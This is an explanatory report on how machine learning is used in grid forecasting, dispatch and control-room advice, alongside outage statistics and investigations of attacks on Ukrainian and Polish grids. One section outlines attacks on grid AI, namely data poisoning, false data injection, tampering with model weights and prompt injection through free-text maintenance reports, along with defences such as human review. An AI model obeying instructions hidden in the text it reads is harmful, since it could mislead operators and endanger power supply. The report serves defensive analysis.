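# Cyber and Physical Threats to AI-Driven Electricity Networks

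## How an electricity network is run and where AI is used

An electricity network, or grid, carries power from generating plants over high-voltage transmission lines to substations, and from there over local distribution wires to homes and businesses. Control-room staff run it around the clock using software. Some of that software now uses machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Utilities use machine learning to forecast demand and to choose which equipment to repair first. Researchers and vendors hope to use it for more tasks, even calculating how much each power plant should produce.

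Grids have always faced hazards, which are sources of harm without intent, such as a hurricane or a failing transformer. They also face threats, which are sources of harm with intent, such as a competent hacker, who chooses when to attack and looks for the network's weakest point. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could enter it or influence what it does. AI adds points to a grid's attack surface, and where they are depends on which parts of the grid's daily operation use AI.

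### Balance, limits and the N-1 criterion

A grid's wires store no useful amount of energy, so generation has to match consumption plus losses in the wires at every moment. Batteries and pumped-water reservoirs can store some energy for later, but an operator has to schedule them much like power plants.

The network's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. Most large plants generate alternating current with heavy rotors that spin in step with each other, at a speed corresponding to 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers draw more power than the plants produce, the difference comes from the rotors' kinetic energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the whole interconnected network. When the plants produce more than customers draw, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises.

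If the generators' rotors hold E megawatt-seconds of energy and generation falls P megawatts (MW) short of demand, the frequency of a 60 Hz grid at first drops by 60 × P / (2 × E) hertz per second. For example, if the rotors hold 300,000 megawatt-seconds and a 1,500 MW plant suddenly fails, the frequency drops by 0.15 Hz per second and, if nothing reacts, passes 59.8 Hz in under a second and a half. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) give 59.8 to 60.2 Hz as an example of the usual frequency range. They warn that a learned model has to register a 0.2 Hz drop as a major event, not noise.

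When the network's frequency falls, automatic controls at the plants raise output within seconds, faster than people could react. A central program called automatic generation control then adjusts selected plants every few seconds. If the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect blocks of customers to keep the power on for the rest. Dispatch is the slower process of deciding, every few minutes, how much each power plant and battery produces so that supply meets demand within the network's limits.

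Voltage must also stay within limits. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place with the power flows nearby, and equipment can malfunction or suffer damage if it is too high or too low. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a band of 5% either side of the nominal value. Lines have limits too, because an overloaded line heats up, sags and may touch a tree.

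Keeping within all these limits right now is not enough, because equipment fails without warning. The N-1 criterion demands that a grid survive the loss of any single major component. Take a city that uses 1,000 MW. Two identical lines, each able to carry 600 MW, connect it to a distant plant that generates at $20 per megawatt-hour, and a plant inside the city generates at $50. With both lines working, the distant plant could supply everything, 500 MW down each line, for $20,000 an hour. But if lightning then took out one line, the other would have to carry 1,000 MW and would soon switch itself off as well. Under N-1 the operator may import only 600 MW and must run the city plant at 400 MW, which brings the cost to $32,000 an hour. (The example ignores losses and the short overloads that real lines tolerate.)

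The criterion covers only one loss at a time, but some events take out several components together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A hurricane or an attacker can bring down both lines in the example, and a flaw in a widely sold device can disable thousands of copies at once. Operators plan for some double losses, such as two circuits on the same towers, but none can afford to plan for every combination.

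### One dispatch cycle

The United States has about 140 primary and backup control centres for transmission, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), and each takes in new data every few seconds. One of the larger operators is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand and some 1,250 generating units. In its review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT clearly separates the AI tools it runs from those it would like to have.

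A cycle begins when sensors in substations and plants report voltages, flows and switch positions to SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that collects grid measurements and sends commands to equipment. SCADA is part of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office computers used for email and billing. A SCADA reading might arrive every four seconds. Newer sensors called phasor measurement units send perhaps 30 readings a second, more than a person can follow. Stewart and colleagues report that control centres are still exploring the use of machine learning to flag odd patterns in these readings. ERCOT lists detecting faulty telemetry among its potential uses of AI.

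Measurements are noisy, late and sometimes missing. State estimation fits them to the equations that govern the network to find the most likely voltages and flows across the whole grid. Bad-data detection then flags measurements that disagree too much with the result. Both use conventional mathematics that is decades old. So far, Choi and colleagues have only proposed that generative AI, meaning models that produce new data resembling what they trained on, could fill in missing data where a grid has few sensors.

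Operators also need forecasts, and machine learning is in everyday use for making them. ERCOT has deployed two forecasting tools, one for how much charge the batteries on its system hold and one for the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can cut their use at short notice. Both tools forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, and both update every hour. Seven models, most of them built from decision trees (chains of if-then questions derived from past data), each produce a forecast, and the tool averages them. For some extreme weather ERCOT adds a neural network, a model made of layers of simple calculations whose numerical weights are adjusted during training. The extra model makes sense because extreme days are rare, so a model trained mostly on ordinary days has few relevant examples to learn from.

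ERCOT's staff view these forecasts through an internal web tool. Other utilities are also turning to AI forecasting. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, has partnered with Google to develop it. Forecasts don't control equipment directly, but they affect dispatch. If a demand forecast is too low, too little generation will be ready.

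With an estimate of the present and a forecast of the next few minutes, the control centre can compute the dispatch. The calculation behind it is optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest dispatch respecting the physics and limits of the network. In outline, it chooses outputs P₁ to Pₙ for the n plants so as to minimise the total cost c₁(P₁) + … + cₙ(Pₙ), on condition that:

- total output equals forecast demand plus losses;
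- every plant stays within its own range;
- every line flow and voltage stays within its limit.

The security-constrained version applies the limits again for each single loss that N-1 requires the grid to survive, so a network with thousands of components adds thousands of sets of conditions. Operators simplify the physics to get an answer in time, but ERCOT says the full calculation is still so slow that it must restrict how many studies it runs in real time.

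A surrogate model, a neural network trained to approximate a slow physical calculation, could remove that bottleneck. Engineers solve optimal power flow for many invented situations and train the network to reproduce the solutions. The trained network then produces an answer in a small fraction of the time, but ordinary training does not guarantee that the answer respects every limit. One remedy is a hybrid in which the network proposes a dispatch and a conventional physics check accepts or rejects it, though a rejection means starting again and loses some of the time saved. Stewart and colleagues describe surrogates as proposed and developed, and ERCOT lists faster optimal power flow only as a potential use.

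Research on unit commitment, the related problem of deciding hours or days ahead which plants to start up, is at a similar stage. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) ran an open competition from November to March, using data from the Irish grid, to test whether AI could speed up these calculations and still be accurate.

Machine learning may come into dispatch sooner as a way to check input data. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous data going into the dispatch calculation. It looks for these errors with hand-written rules, but some could go unnoticed for more than six months. In August 2025 it was developing a tool that combines statistical tests with machine learning to find them faster. These errors were accidental and nobody was trying to hide them, so false data planted by an attacker might go unnoticed for even longer.

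In the last step of the cycle, the control centre sends each plant a set-point, the output it should move to, and the plant's own controls adjust fuel, steam or battery current. The next SCADA readings show the result, and the cycle repeats. For this step, researchers have studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, usually in a simulator. Stewart and colleagues write that operators of real grids are still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation.

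Automatic control by learned models is closest to routine use among distributed energy resources (DERs), the small generators, batteries and controllable loads connected near customers at the edge of the network. Software makes the decisions because no operator could approve each action of several hundred home batteries. Stewart and colleagues list commercial products from GE Vernova, Uplight and Kraken that use AI to schedule such devices. The meter maker Itron, whose platform covers more than 13 million devices, is adding hardware that can run AI models inside the meter. These product descriptions give little indication of how much power the systems control on a given day, and vendors use the term "AI" loosely.

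It is also hard to tell how much automation achieved in Entergy Louisiana's system, which uses smart-meter data and has reportedly prevented 536 outages. Stewart and colleagues count the system as automatic optimisation, but their description covers both automatic rerouting of power and predictions of transformer failure that repair crews then act on.

### Advice to operators

Control rooms have begun using large language models to advise staff. These models are trained on huge amounts of text and generate text in reply to a request. The best-documented case is California ISO, which operates most of California's grid. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe its pilot of Genie, a tool from the software company OATI, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. Genie helps staff check requests to take lines and plants out of service for maintenance. It looks for anomalies in a new request,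 extracts facts such as which transmission paths the work affects, and recommends next steps based on procedures and similar past events. An engineer can ask which requests might limit Path 66 (a major link between California and Oregon) tomorrow and get an answer that cites its source documents.

The studies that keep the grid within N-1 depend on these records. In the two-line example, if one line is out for maintenance tomorrow but the record shows it in service, planners would schedule 600 MW of imports. N-1 would permit none, because losing the remaining line would cut off the distant plant.

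California ISO says Genie only makes suggestions and its operators keep final authority. The tool consists of many small programs, called agents, that each do one task. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the developers test each agent separately before connecting the agents to the outage system. In 2025, the plan was to let users try the prototype by the end of the year.

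EPRI's alarm assistant, aLLarMa, is at an earlier stage, with a public demonstration site. A disturbance can set off many alarms at once, and aLLarMa lets an operator ask in plain English which voltage alarms are active at a substation, or which alarms keep switching on and off. It returns a table, a diagram and an explanation. In 2026 EPRI added basic suggested actions. This was a small change to the software but a larger change to its role, because it now advises operators as well as informing them. ERCOT lists language models that recommend emergency actions, including cutting off customers to protect the grid, among future possibilities.

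An AI tool is advisory, rather than automatic, when its output must go through a person before it affects equipment. This distinction is useful, but it can make advisory tools seem safer than they are. California ISO wants help because checking a high volume of requests by hand is repetitive and slow, but under those conditions a tired engineer may start to approve whatever the tool suggests. Stewart and colleagues list this among the operational risks, warning that reliance on AI can reduce manual checks until a hidden fault becomes critical. In some cases, an automatic system with a strict physics check on its output could be safer than an advisory tool whose suggestions nobody has time to verify.

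### How far "AI-driven" describes real grids

Broadly defined, an AI dispatch system is a dispatch process in which a learned model supplies forecasts, grid estimates, recommendations or set-points. Any control centre that schedules plants using a machine-learned demand forecast meets this definition, and such forecasts are common. If "AI-driven" means that a learned model sets the output of large power plants, it is a research goal, and none of the tools at California ISO, ERCOT or EPRI does this.

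In late 2026, utilities were using AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, but were holding back elsewhere because its outputs were uneven or impossible to audit (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). One expert told Wilden that the typical utility could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read or why it had acted as it did. Much of the current work is in planning, where mistakes take months to have an effect and engineers have time to catch them. For example, ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning for interconnection studies, which determine how a new plant or large customer would affect the grid (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*).

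Electricity networks are moving towards using more AI in operations. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools that support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, was more cautious after its own trials. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes enormous potential that the industry will not realise overnight. Utility Dive reports that an audit of utilities' AI use in New York has already identified a "growing dependency" as a risk.

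### What AI adds to the attack surface

Attackers can target a grid without AI through its SCADA links, control-room computers, staff passwords and suppliers' remote connections. If the grid uses AI, they can also target the AI's training data, live inputs, model files, suppliers and cloud links, and, for language models, the text they process.

An attacker who can alter a model's training data may be able to plant an error that surfaces months later, a technique called data poisoning. Grid models draw on years of meter readings, weather data, fault logs and repair notes, often from separate databases with different owners, and ERCOT describes much of its own data as incomplete, inconsistent and dispersed. Data in this condition makes tampering harder to notice and produces bad models even when there is no attacker. Simulated training data can also produce bad models if it leaves out difficult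 situations that will eventually occur on the real grid.

Once a model is running, attackers can target its live inputs through false data injection, which means altering measurements so that the control centre forms a wrong picture of the grid. This kind of attack predates AI, but learned models increase the risk in two ways. They can be vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are chosen to cause large errors even when the change looks trivial to a person. They also bring new kinds of data into decisions. ERCOT points out that data nobody previously considered sensitive may need protection once a machine-learning tool uses it for critical operations. For example, losing a weather feed is a nuisance if people only glance at it, but it becomes a security matter when a forecast that guides dispatch depends on it.

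A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Someone who can change the file can change the model's behaviour without tampering with any sensors. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a maintenance model whose altered weights make it less sensitive to overheating. Theft is also a threat, because an attacker with a copy can study the model's mistakes in private.

Suppliers and cloud links extend the attack surface beyond the utility's own systems. Genie works on California ISO's internal data, and OATI's *Under the Hood of CAISOs AI Outage Management Pilot* says OATI hosts the tool in its own private data centres, so the tool's security depends partly on OATI's. EPRI's aLLarMa can run either on a local server with no internet connection or in a private cloud with access to the most capable commercial models. Security rules slow the move to the cloud. ERCOT has to follow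 the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and it says some definitions in them may need revision before they can accommodate critical grid systems in the cloud. Smaller utilities, which often face lighter regulation and lack the staff to build their own tools, tend to buy them. If many of them buy products built on the same underlying model, a flaw in that model could cause failures at all of them, and a supplier's outage during a storm, when the tool is most needed, could leave them all without it.

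The newest way to attack grid software is through the text that a language model reads. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides text in the model's input and the model wrongly follows it as an instruction. Older grid software had no comparable weakness because it did not treat comments in a maintenance request as instructions. A tool like Genie is useful because it processes free-text reports from many companies outside the control room, but those reports could also carry hidden instructions. Good design can limit the damage. EPRI says it keeps operational data securely separate from the language model in aLLarMa. California ISO has a person decide what to do with each suggestion, which works as a safeguard only as long as that person still checks the original request.

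## What outage records show about storms, equipment failure and hacking

Power companies record when their customers lose power and for how long. In these records, storms account for most of the lost time, everyday faults for most of the rest, and hackers for almost none. It is unclear whether hackers will continue to cause so little lost time, because the records mostly describe grids that made little use of AI and because attackers can improve.

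### Frequency, size and duration

A customer-hour is one customer without power for one hour, so an outage that cuts power to 1,000 customers for three hours totals 3,000 customer-hours. Analysts can use the unit to compare a short outage in a large area with a long one in a small area. A customer is roughly one electricity meter, which may serve a family of four or a whole hospital, so an outage usually affects more people than customers.

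The US Energy Information Administration collects outage figures from utilities. According to its *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025), the average US customer spent 11 hours without power in 2024, nearly twice the annual average of the previous decade. Major events such as hurricanes Beryl, Helene and Milton accounted for 80% of that time.

The EIA's *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State* has a slightly lower total, 611 minutes (10.2 hours), and separates the frequency of interruptions from their duration. The average customer had 1.52 interruptions in 2024. About two thirds of these (1.04) occurred outside major events, but they added up to only 126 minutes, a fifth of the total. Major events accounted for the remaining 0.48 interruptions and 485 minutes, an average of about 17 hours per interruption, compared with two hours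 for the others.

Outage time from major events varies far more from year to year than outage time from ordinary causes, which barely changes. In South Carolina, ordinary outages averaged 126 minutes per customer in 2023 and 118 in 2024. Hurricane Helene raised total outage time there from 167 minutes to 3,137, or more than two days, an increase that could not have been predicted from the 2023 figures alone.

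Under the usual industry standard, a "major event" is any day on which customers are without power for longer than a threshold based on the previous five years, whatever the cause. A cyberattack that blacked out a large city would probably go into the same category as a hurricane.

Poor equipment can leave customers without power for many hours a year even without a major event. The EIA's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* reports that customers on the island lost an average of 36 hours in 2025, excluding major events, 19% more than the year before. The comparable figure for the mainland is about two hours. Those 36 hours are also more than three times what the average US customer lost in 2024 from all causes, including hurricanes.

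### What happens on the worst days

NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, tracks large power plants and high-voltage lines but not local distribution wires. It scores each day by how much generation, transmission and customer demand the grid lost. In NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), the ten highest-scoring days of 2024 all coincided with severe weather, as did the ten highest from 2020 to 2024. The worst day of 2024 was the day Hurricane Helene hit, with a score of 4.7. One day during the February 2021 deep freeze scored 26.

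Hurricane Helene caused 431 outages of high-voltage lines and transformers, more than any other event since at least 2015. Utilities restored 95% of this equipment within eight days, but the last piece took over a month. Even so, NERC found that outages on the high-voltage grid are becoming shorter and less severe overall, and that restoration is getting faster.

NERC also ranks the causes of transmission outages on the worst days of 2024 by the capacity they took out of service:

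| Cause | Capacity lost (megavolt-amperes, a unit close to megawatts) |
|---|---|
| Weather other than lightning | 320,000 |
| Vegetation | 52,000 |
| Failed substation equipment | 52,000 |
| Lightning | 42,000 |
| "Foreign interference" | 33,000 |

The last label covers birds, vehicles, balloons and other objects that touch the lines, not actions by foreign governments. The ranking overstates how much weather matters on a normal day because it includes only extreme days, most of which are storm days.

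Weather and equipment failure are hard to separate in outage records. A plant that shuts down because a valve froze can count as an equipment failure in one table and as part of a weather event in another. NERC ranks faults in fuel and combustion systems, electrical faults and faults in auxiliary systems as the top causes of power plant outages on extreme days, but the five worst days for power plants in 2024, 13 to 17 January, fell during a winter storm.

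Equipment can also deteriorate for reasons other than weather. In 2025, the forced outage rate of conventional plants (roughly the share of capacity that breakdowns make unavailable) rose to 9.2%, above the historical norm of 7–8%, according to the American Public Power Association's (2026) summary of NERC's latest annual report. Coal plants and combined-cycle gas plants caused most of the increase, and Utility Dive reports that most large coal units are over 40 years old.

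Plants are doing better in cold weather, however. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) reports that better preparation and transfers of power between regions helped operators avoid planned blackouts. Utilities have learned from earlier storms, so records of past winter failures overstate the danger from the next storm of the same strength.

### Software faults and sabotage

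Control-room software fails fairly often, usually without affecting customers. NERC counted 42 significant failures of energy management systems in 2024, up from 33 in 2023. Operators use these systems, which include SCADA and state estimation, to monitor and control the grid. None of the 42 failures caused any loss of generation, transmission lines or customer supply.

In ten of the recorded events, operators lost state estimation or the program that checks whether the grid could survive the next equipment failure. NERC mainly blames how operators model neighbouring grids. Many have extended their models beyond their own territory to detect problems earlier, which has exposed them to more inaccurate data. AI dispatch systems that draw on many outside sources face the same trade-off.

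Protection relays, which automatically disconnect faulty equipment within a fraction of a second, failed to work as intended 1,085 times in 2024, or in about 6% of operations. The most common reasons were wrong settings and malfunctioning relays. Of the 60 transmission events that NERC analysed that year, 34 involved a relay error. Relays act too fast for anyone to check them first, so a wrong setting can turn a small fault into a larger one.

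Attackers can cause outages without access to software. In December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some of them for about four days. In 2013, gunfire disabled 17 large transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, but operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. Vandalism, terrorism and other malicious acts, which NERC records under their own cause code, were not among the five leading causes of transmission outages on the worst days of 2024.

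### Two blackouts without an attacker

On 14 August 2003, tree branches and a software bug started the largest blackout in North American history, which left about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada without power. A joint US–Canadian task force later reconstructed the events.

Early that afternoon, the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. The operators' screens didn't show the failure, so the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the utility had let grow too tall, and automatically switched off. Neighbouring grid companies phoned about the problems they were seeing, but the operators trusted their own screens.

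The regional coordinator could have caught the mistake, but its state estimation program was not working for much of the afternoon. An analyst had corrected a data error and then forgotten to turn the program's automatic mode back on. With three lines out of service, their power moved to other lines and overloaded them. After a fourth major line switched off, the failure spread as far as New York and Ontario within minutes.

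Each of these faults was ordinary, and following the N-1 criterion should have kept the first one from spreading. After losing a line, operators are supposed to adjust the dispatch so that the grid can survive losing another. FirstEnergy's operators didn't do this because they didn't know they had lost a line. An AI tool that stops updating but keeps displaying plausible output could mislead operators in the same way.

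The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 happened because voltage rose too high, not because of a shortage of generation. In its final report, a European expert panel named several interacting causes, including unstable swings in the grid, weak voltage control and the rapid disconnection of power plants.

On 28 April 2025, rising voltage caused a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal. Long, lightly loaded lines tend to push voltage up. Power plants can lower it by absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work, but plants in Spain did not absorb enough that day. As the voltage rose, some plants switched off to protect themselves, which removed any voltage control they had been providing. The voltage then rose further and more plants switched off, until the mainland grid of both countries collapsed within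 seconds. This was a common-cause failure, in which protective settings that made sense for each plant led many plants to react to the same high voltage. The Spanish government's inquiry found no sign of a cyberattack.

### How hacking compares

Johansmeyer (2025), who works in reinsurance, asks whether hackers could cause a blackout severe enough to set off civil unrest. No such blackout has happened, so *Lights Out* compares three related cases. The 2003 blackout is an example of an outage that affects a very large number of people, and Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in 2021, is an example of one that lasts a long time. The third case is Russia's 2015 attack on the Ukrainian grid, which disrupted electricity supply more than any other cyberattack.

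Johansmeyer chose the cases because they were extreme and well documented. They are useful for comparing the worst events so far, but three cases chosen this way cannot show how likely such events are. Johansmeyer left out the Iberian blackout because early estimates of its cost ranged from tens of millions to 4.5 billion euros.

To gauge how often cyberattacks hit energy facilities, Johansmeyer uses a database of cyber operations kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. It lists 873 operations from 2005 to 2023. Only eight destroyed data or sabotaged systems at energy facilities, and some of those may have been aimed at nuclear weapons programmes rather than electricity supply.

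Eight out of 873 is 0.9%, but this is not the chance that an attack on a grid succeeds, because most of the operations were espionage, many had nothing to do with energy, and nobody knows how many failed attempts are missing from the list. Johansmeyer argues that unrecorded attacks probably had little effect. This is plausible for blackouts, which are hard to hide, but an intruder who has gained access and is waiting for a reason to use it would also go unrecorded.

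Customer-hours allow a direct comparison of the damage. The table adds a recent hurricane, Isaias, from *160K customers without power in Southeastern US as Hurricane Isaias recovery enters third day* (Walton, 2026).

| Event | Cause | Who lost power | Duration | Customer-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Hacking | 230,000 customers | 1 to 6 hours | 0.2 to 1.4 million |
| Moore County, 2022 | Gunfire | 45,000 customers | Up to about 4 days | At most 4.3 million |
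| Isaias, 2026 | Hurricane | 950,000 customers at the peak, 160,000 on the third day | First two days only | About 27 million |
| Ida in Louisiana, 2021 | Hurricane | 1 million households | A week or more | About 168 million |
| North America, 2003 | Line faults and failed software | 50 million people, or perhaps 20 million customers | Hours to days | 200 million if the average was 10 hours |

The Isaias figure is based on the assumption that repairs proceeded steadily. The 2003 figure is based on an assumed 2.5 people per customer and a ten-hour average that is only an illustration. New York City took about 29 hours to get all its power back, but many other places recovered much sooner.

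The estimate of 168 million customer-hours for Ida is reasonable and may be too low. It multiplies a million households by the 168 hours in a week, although utilities don't reconnect everyone at once. Johansmeyer writes that over a million households lacked power for more than a week and that nearly half still lacked it "a week later". If this means that half had power again after one week, and repairs continued at the same pace, the total is 126 million customer-hours in the first week plus 42 million in the second, which matches the estimate. If it means that all million households waited a full week and half of them waited two, the total is at least 252 million.

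The Ukrainian figure is uncertain because Johansmeyer counts 230,000 people, while other accounts of the attack count customers. If the 230,000 were people, only about 92,000 customers lost power, and they lost at most 0.55 million customer-hours. The table treats the 230,000 as customers, which makes the attack look larger.

Ida caused about 120 times as many customer-hours of outage as the upper limit for the Ukrainian attack. The hurricane cut off about four times as many customers for about 28 times as long, so most of the difference comes from how long the outages lasted.

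Johansmeyer attributes the difference to what has to be repaired. Damage from hacking is often reversible, because the lines and transformers are still there and staff can restore service once they regain control. Hurricanes break the equipment. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton, one utility, Duke Energy, needed 16,000 replacement transformers, which were already in short supply.

This argument depends on attackers leaving both the equipment and the means of recovery intact. In April 2022, Russian hackers tried to cut power to 2 million people in Ukraine with malware designed to hinder restoration. Defenders stopped the attack, so it is not known how long the outage would have lasted. Johansmeyer still thinks an outage of a week or more would be unlikely, but one stopped attack is weak evidence for that.

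Russia later got the result it wanted with air strikes, which left 4.5 million people without power in November 2022. Johansmeyer takes this as evidence that bombs are more effective than hacking for states that want to cause a blackout. That may be right for a country already at war, but bombing is a harder choice for a government that wants to avoid open war or hide its role.

### From past outages to future risk

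If a country has gone 20 years without a blackout caused by hackers, that record is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with one such blackout every seven years on average. This assumes that the chance of one, p, is the same every year. The probability of 20 years without one is then (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%.

If each of those blackouts caused as many lost customer-hours as Ida, the average loss would be about 24 million customer-hours a year. US customers lost around 1.6 billion customer-hours in 2024, based on 10.2 hours for each of some 160 million customers. Even under this pessimistic assumption, the average yearly loss from hacking would be only 1.5% of the 2024 total from all causes. The calculation supports Johansmeyer's view that storms deserve more concern than the headlines about hacking suggest.

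But it assumes that the annual chance stays the same and that no attack is worse than Hurricane Ida, and neither assumption is safe. Unlike hurricanes, attackers can study why an attempt failed, copy a method that worked or wait for a war. The 2022 malware is an example of such adaptation, since it targeted the quick recovery that had limited the damage in 2015.

Rare hazards also leave little data. A solar storm blacked out Quebec in 1989, but North America's grid stayed stable in May 2024 through the strongest solar storm in over two decades. Engineers can supplement the short record of solar storms with physics, and forecasters can warn grid operators in advance, but no comparable physics predicts what a hostile government will do.

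Storm records are also an imperfect guide to future outages, because the weather is changing. NERC calls major weather events the greatest risk to reliability and says they are becoming more frequent, more widespread and longer. An earlier NERC assessment, from 2023, ranked cyberattacks as the security risk most likely to affect the industry. The two judgements are compatible because NERC can measure the harm from weather in past outages, but must base its concern about hackers mostly on what they might do next.

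Johansmeyer answers the charge of complacency by arguing that better defences partly explain the mild record. Over 90% of the losses from the largest cyber incidents since 1998 occurred between 1998 and 2008, and Johansmeyer attributes the decline to improved security. Those losses cover the whole economy, so they are only indirect evidence about electricity. Losses may also have fallen because attackers turned from sabotage to espionage and extortion, which pay better.

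If Johansmeyer is right about defences, few attacks have succeeded because defenders have kept up with attackers, and the number will stay low only if they continue to do so. Johansmeyer accepts this and does not recommend spending less on security, but advises maintaining prevention while putting more effort into rapid, rehearsed recovery. This fits the finding that duration accounts for most of the difference between Ida and the Ukrainian attack.

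Outage records are of limited use for assessing AI dispatch systems, partly because NERC's cause codes for transmission outages include none for errors by a learned model. If a manipulated forecast left a region short of power, the resulting line failures would probably appear under equipment or system conditions, and only a detailed investigation would trace them to the forecast.

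## What investigations of attacks on power grids found

The best-documented cyberattacks on power grids took place in Ukraine and Poland. Hackers cut off power to customers in Ukraine in 2015, 2016 and 2022. In Poland in December 2025, hackers damaged equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms without stopping production. In the attacks with the most evidence, the attackers mostly logged in with valid passwords and misused ordinary controls. None of the published investigations describes an attack on a grid's AI model.

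### Ukraine, 2015

On 23 December 2015, hackers switched off about 30 substations in Ukraine. They had entered the office networks of three regional distribution companies by sending staff emails that carried malicious software (malware). From there they reached the SCADA systems and opened circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect lines. According to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's team for industrial control systems, the hackers did this remotely with legitimate login details obtained by unknown means. The SCADA systems carried out the commands because they looked the same as an operator's.

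The hackers also tried to slow the recovery. They corrupted the devices that link substation equipment to the control network, turned off backup power for servers and telephones, and erased files on many computers. They jammed a call centre so customers could not find out what was happening.

Crews restored power within six hours, which Behr and Sobczak (2016) credit to the substations' Soviet-era manual controls. Most customers probably waited much less than that. Ukraine's energy ministry put the undelivered electricity at 73 megawatt-hours at most, or about a third of a kilowatt-hour per customer, which is roughly what a household uses in an hour. If that figure is right, the attack caused about 0.2 million customer-hours of outage, the bottom of the range given earlier.

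All three companies were still running under "constrained operations" two months after the power came back, according to the US statement quoted in Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT Confirms Cyber Intrusions Behind Ukraine Power Outages* (2016).

Early reports understated the attack, according to E-ISAC, the North American grid's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute. The first count of 80,000 affected customers was based on an update from one company. It rose to 225,000 when it emerged that the hackers had hit three companies.

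Insurance Journal (2016) reported that Ukraine's security service blamed Russia and that the American firm iSight Partners named a Russian hacking group called Sandworm. Researchers commonly identify Sandworm with Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russians over Sandworm attacks.

### Ukraine, 2016 and 2022

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, hackers opened the breakers at a transmission substation outside Kyiv. The city lost about a fifth of its electricity supply for just over an hour. The hackers used Industroyer, malware that can send commands to grid equipment using the equipment's own communication protocols, so they didn't have to control the breakers through an operator's screen.

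The outage may have been only the first step in the attack. Analysts at the security firm Dragos concluded from logs that the hackers wiped the substation's computer about an hour later and then tried to disable four protective relays. If operators had re-energised the lines without working relays, a fault could have destroyed equipment or injured staff. The attempt failed because the hackers sent the commands to the wrong network addresses.

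Dragos inferred the hackers' intentions, and less first-hand evidence is public than for the 2015 attack, after which US investigators interviewed the companies. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) relied on published sources and SANS's own analysis. If Dragos is right, the hackers planned to cause damage by exploiting the operators' quick recovery, which had been their main strength in 2015.

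ESET, a Slovak security firm, reported that Sandworm tried to use a new version of Industroyer in the attack that Ukrainian defenders stopped in April 2022. Sandworm did cause an outage in October 2022 by misusing a substation's own control software during a wave of Russian missile strikes, the security firm Mandiant reported a year later. Mandiant did not say how many customers lost power or for how long.

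### Poland's wind and solar farms

The attacks in Poland took place on 29 December 2025, during snow and freezing weather. The fullest account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams.

Each wind or solar farm feeds the grid through a small substation, usually with no staff on site. At every affected substation, the remote-access device could be reached from the internet and required only a password. The hackers reset these devices and erased the logs at the end of the attack, so CERT Polska could not establish how they first got in. Some of the devices had gone unpatched for long periods. Companies in the industry also often reuse passwords, so one stolen password may have given the hackers access to several sites.

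Once inside, the hackers found that much of the equipment still had its factory passwords. They damaged the controllers that send each farm's measurements to the distribution company and receive commands from it. They loaded corrupted software onto some controllers, which made them restart endlessly, and deleted all the files on others. They also gave communication devices unreachable addresses to delay repairs. At least part of the attack was crudely automated. The hackers went through the devices in order of address, and when an attempt failed, they did not go on to the next device.

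The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska warned that the hackers had enough access to interrupt production. It also judged that losing all 30 or so sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

That judgement is plausible. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* gives an estimate of 1.2 gigawatts for the affected capacity, about 5% of Poland's output. Poland shares an interconnected grid with most of continental Europe, which keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. But a larger attack could exceed those reserves, and Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* (2026) points out that distributed energy sites often have the same configuration, so a method that works at one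 can work at many.

### Poland's heat and power plants

On the same day, hackers attacked a plant that produces electricity and supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Someone had been exploring its network since March, showing particular interest in computers with "scada" in their names. CERT Polska could not confirm that this earlier intruder was the group that attacked in December.

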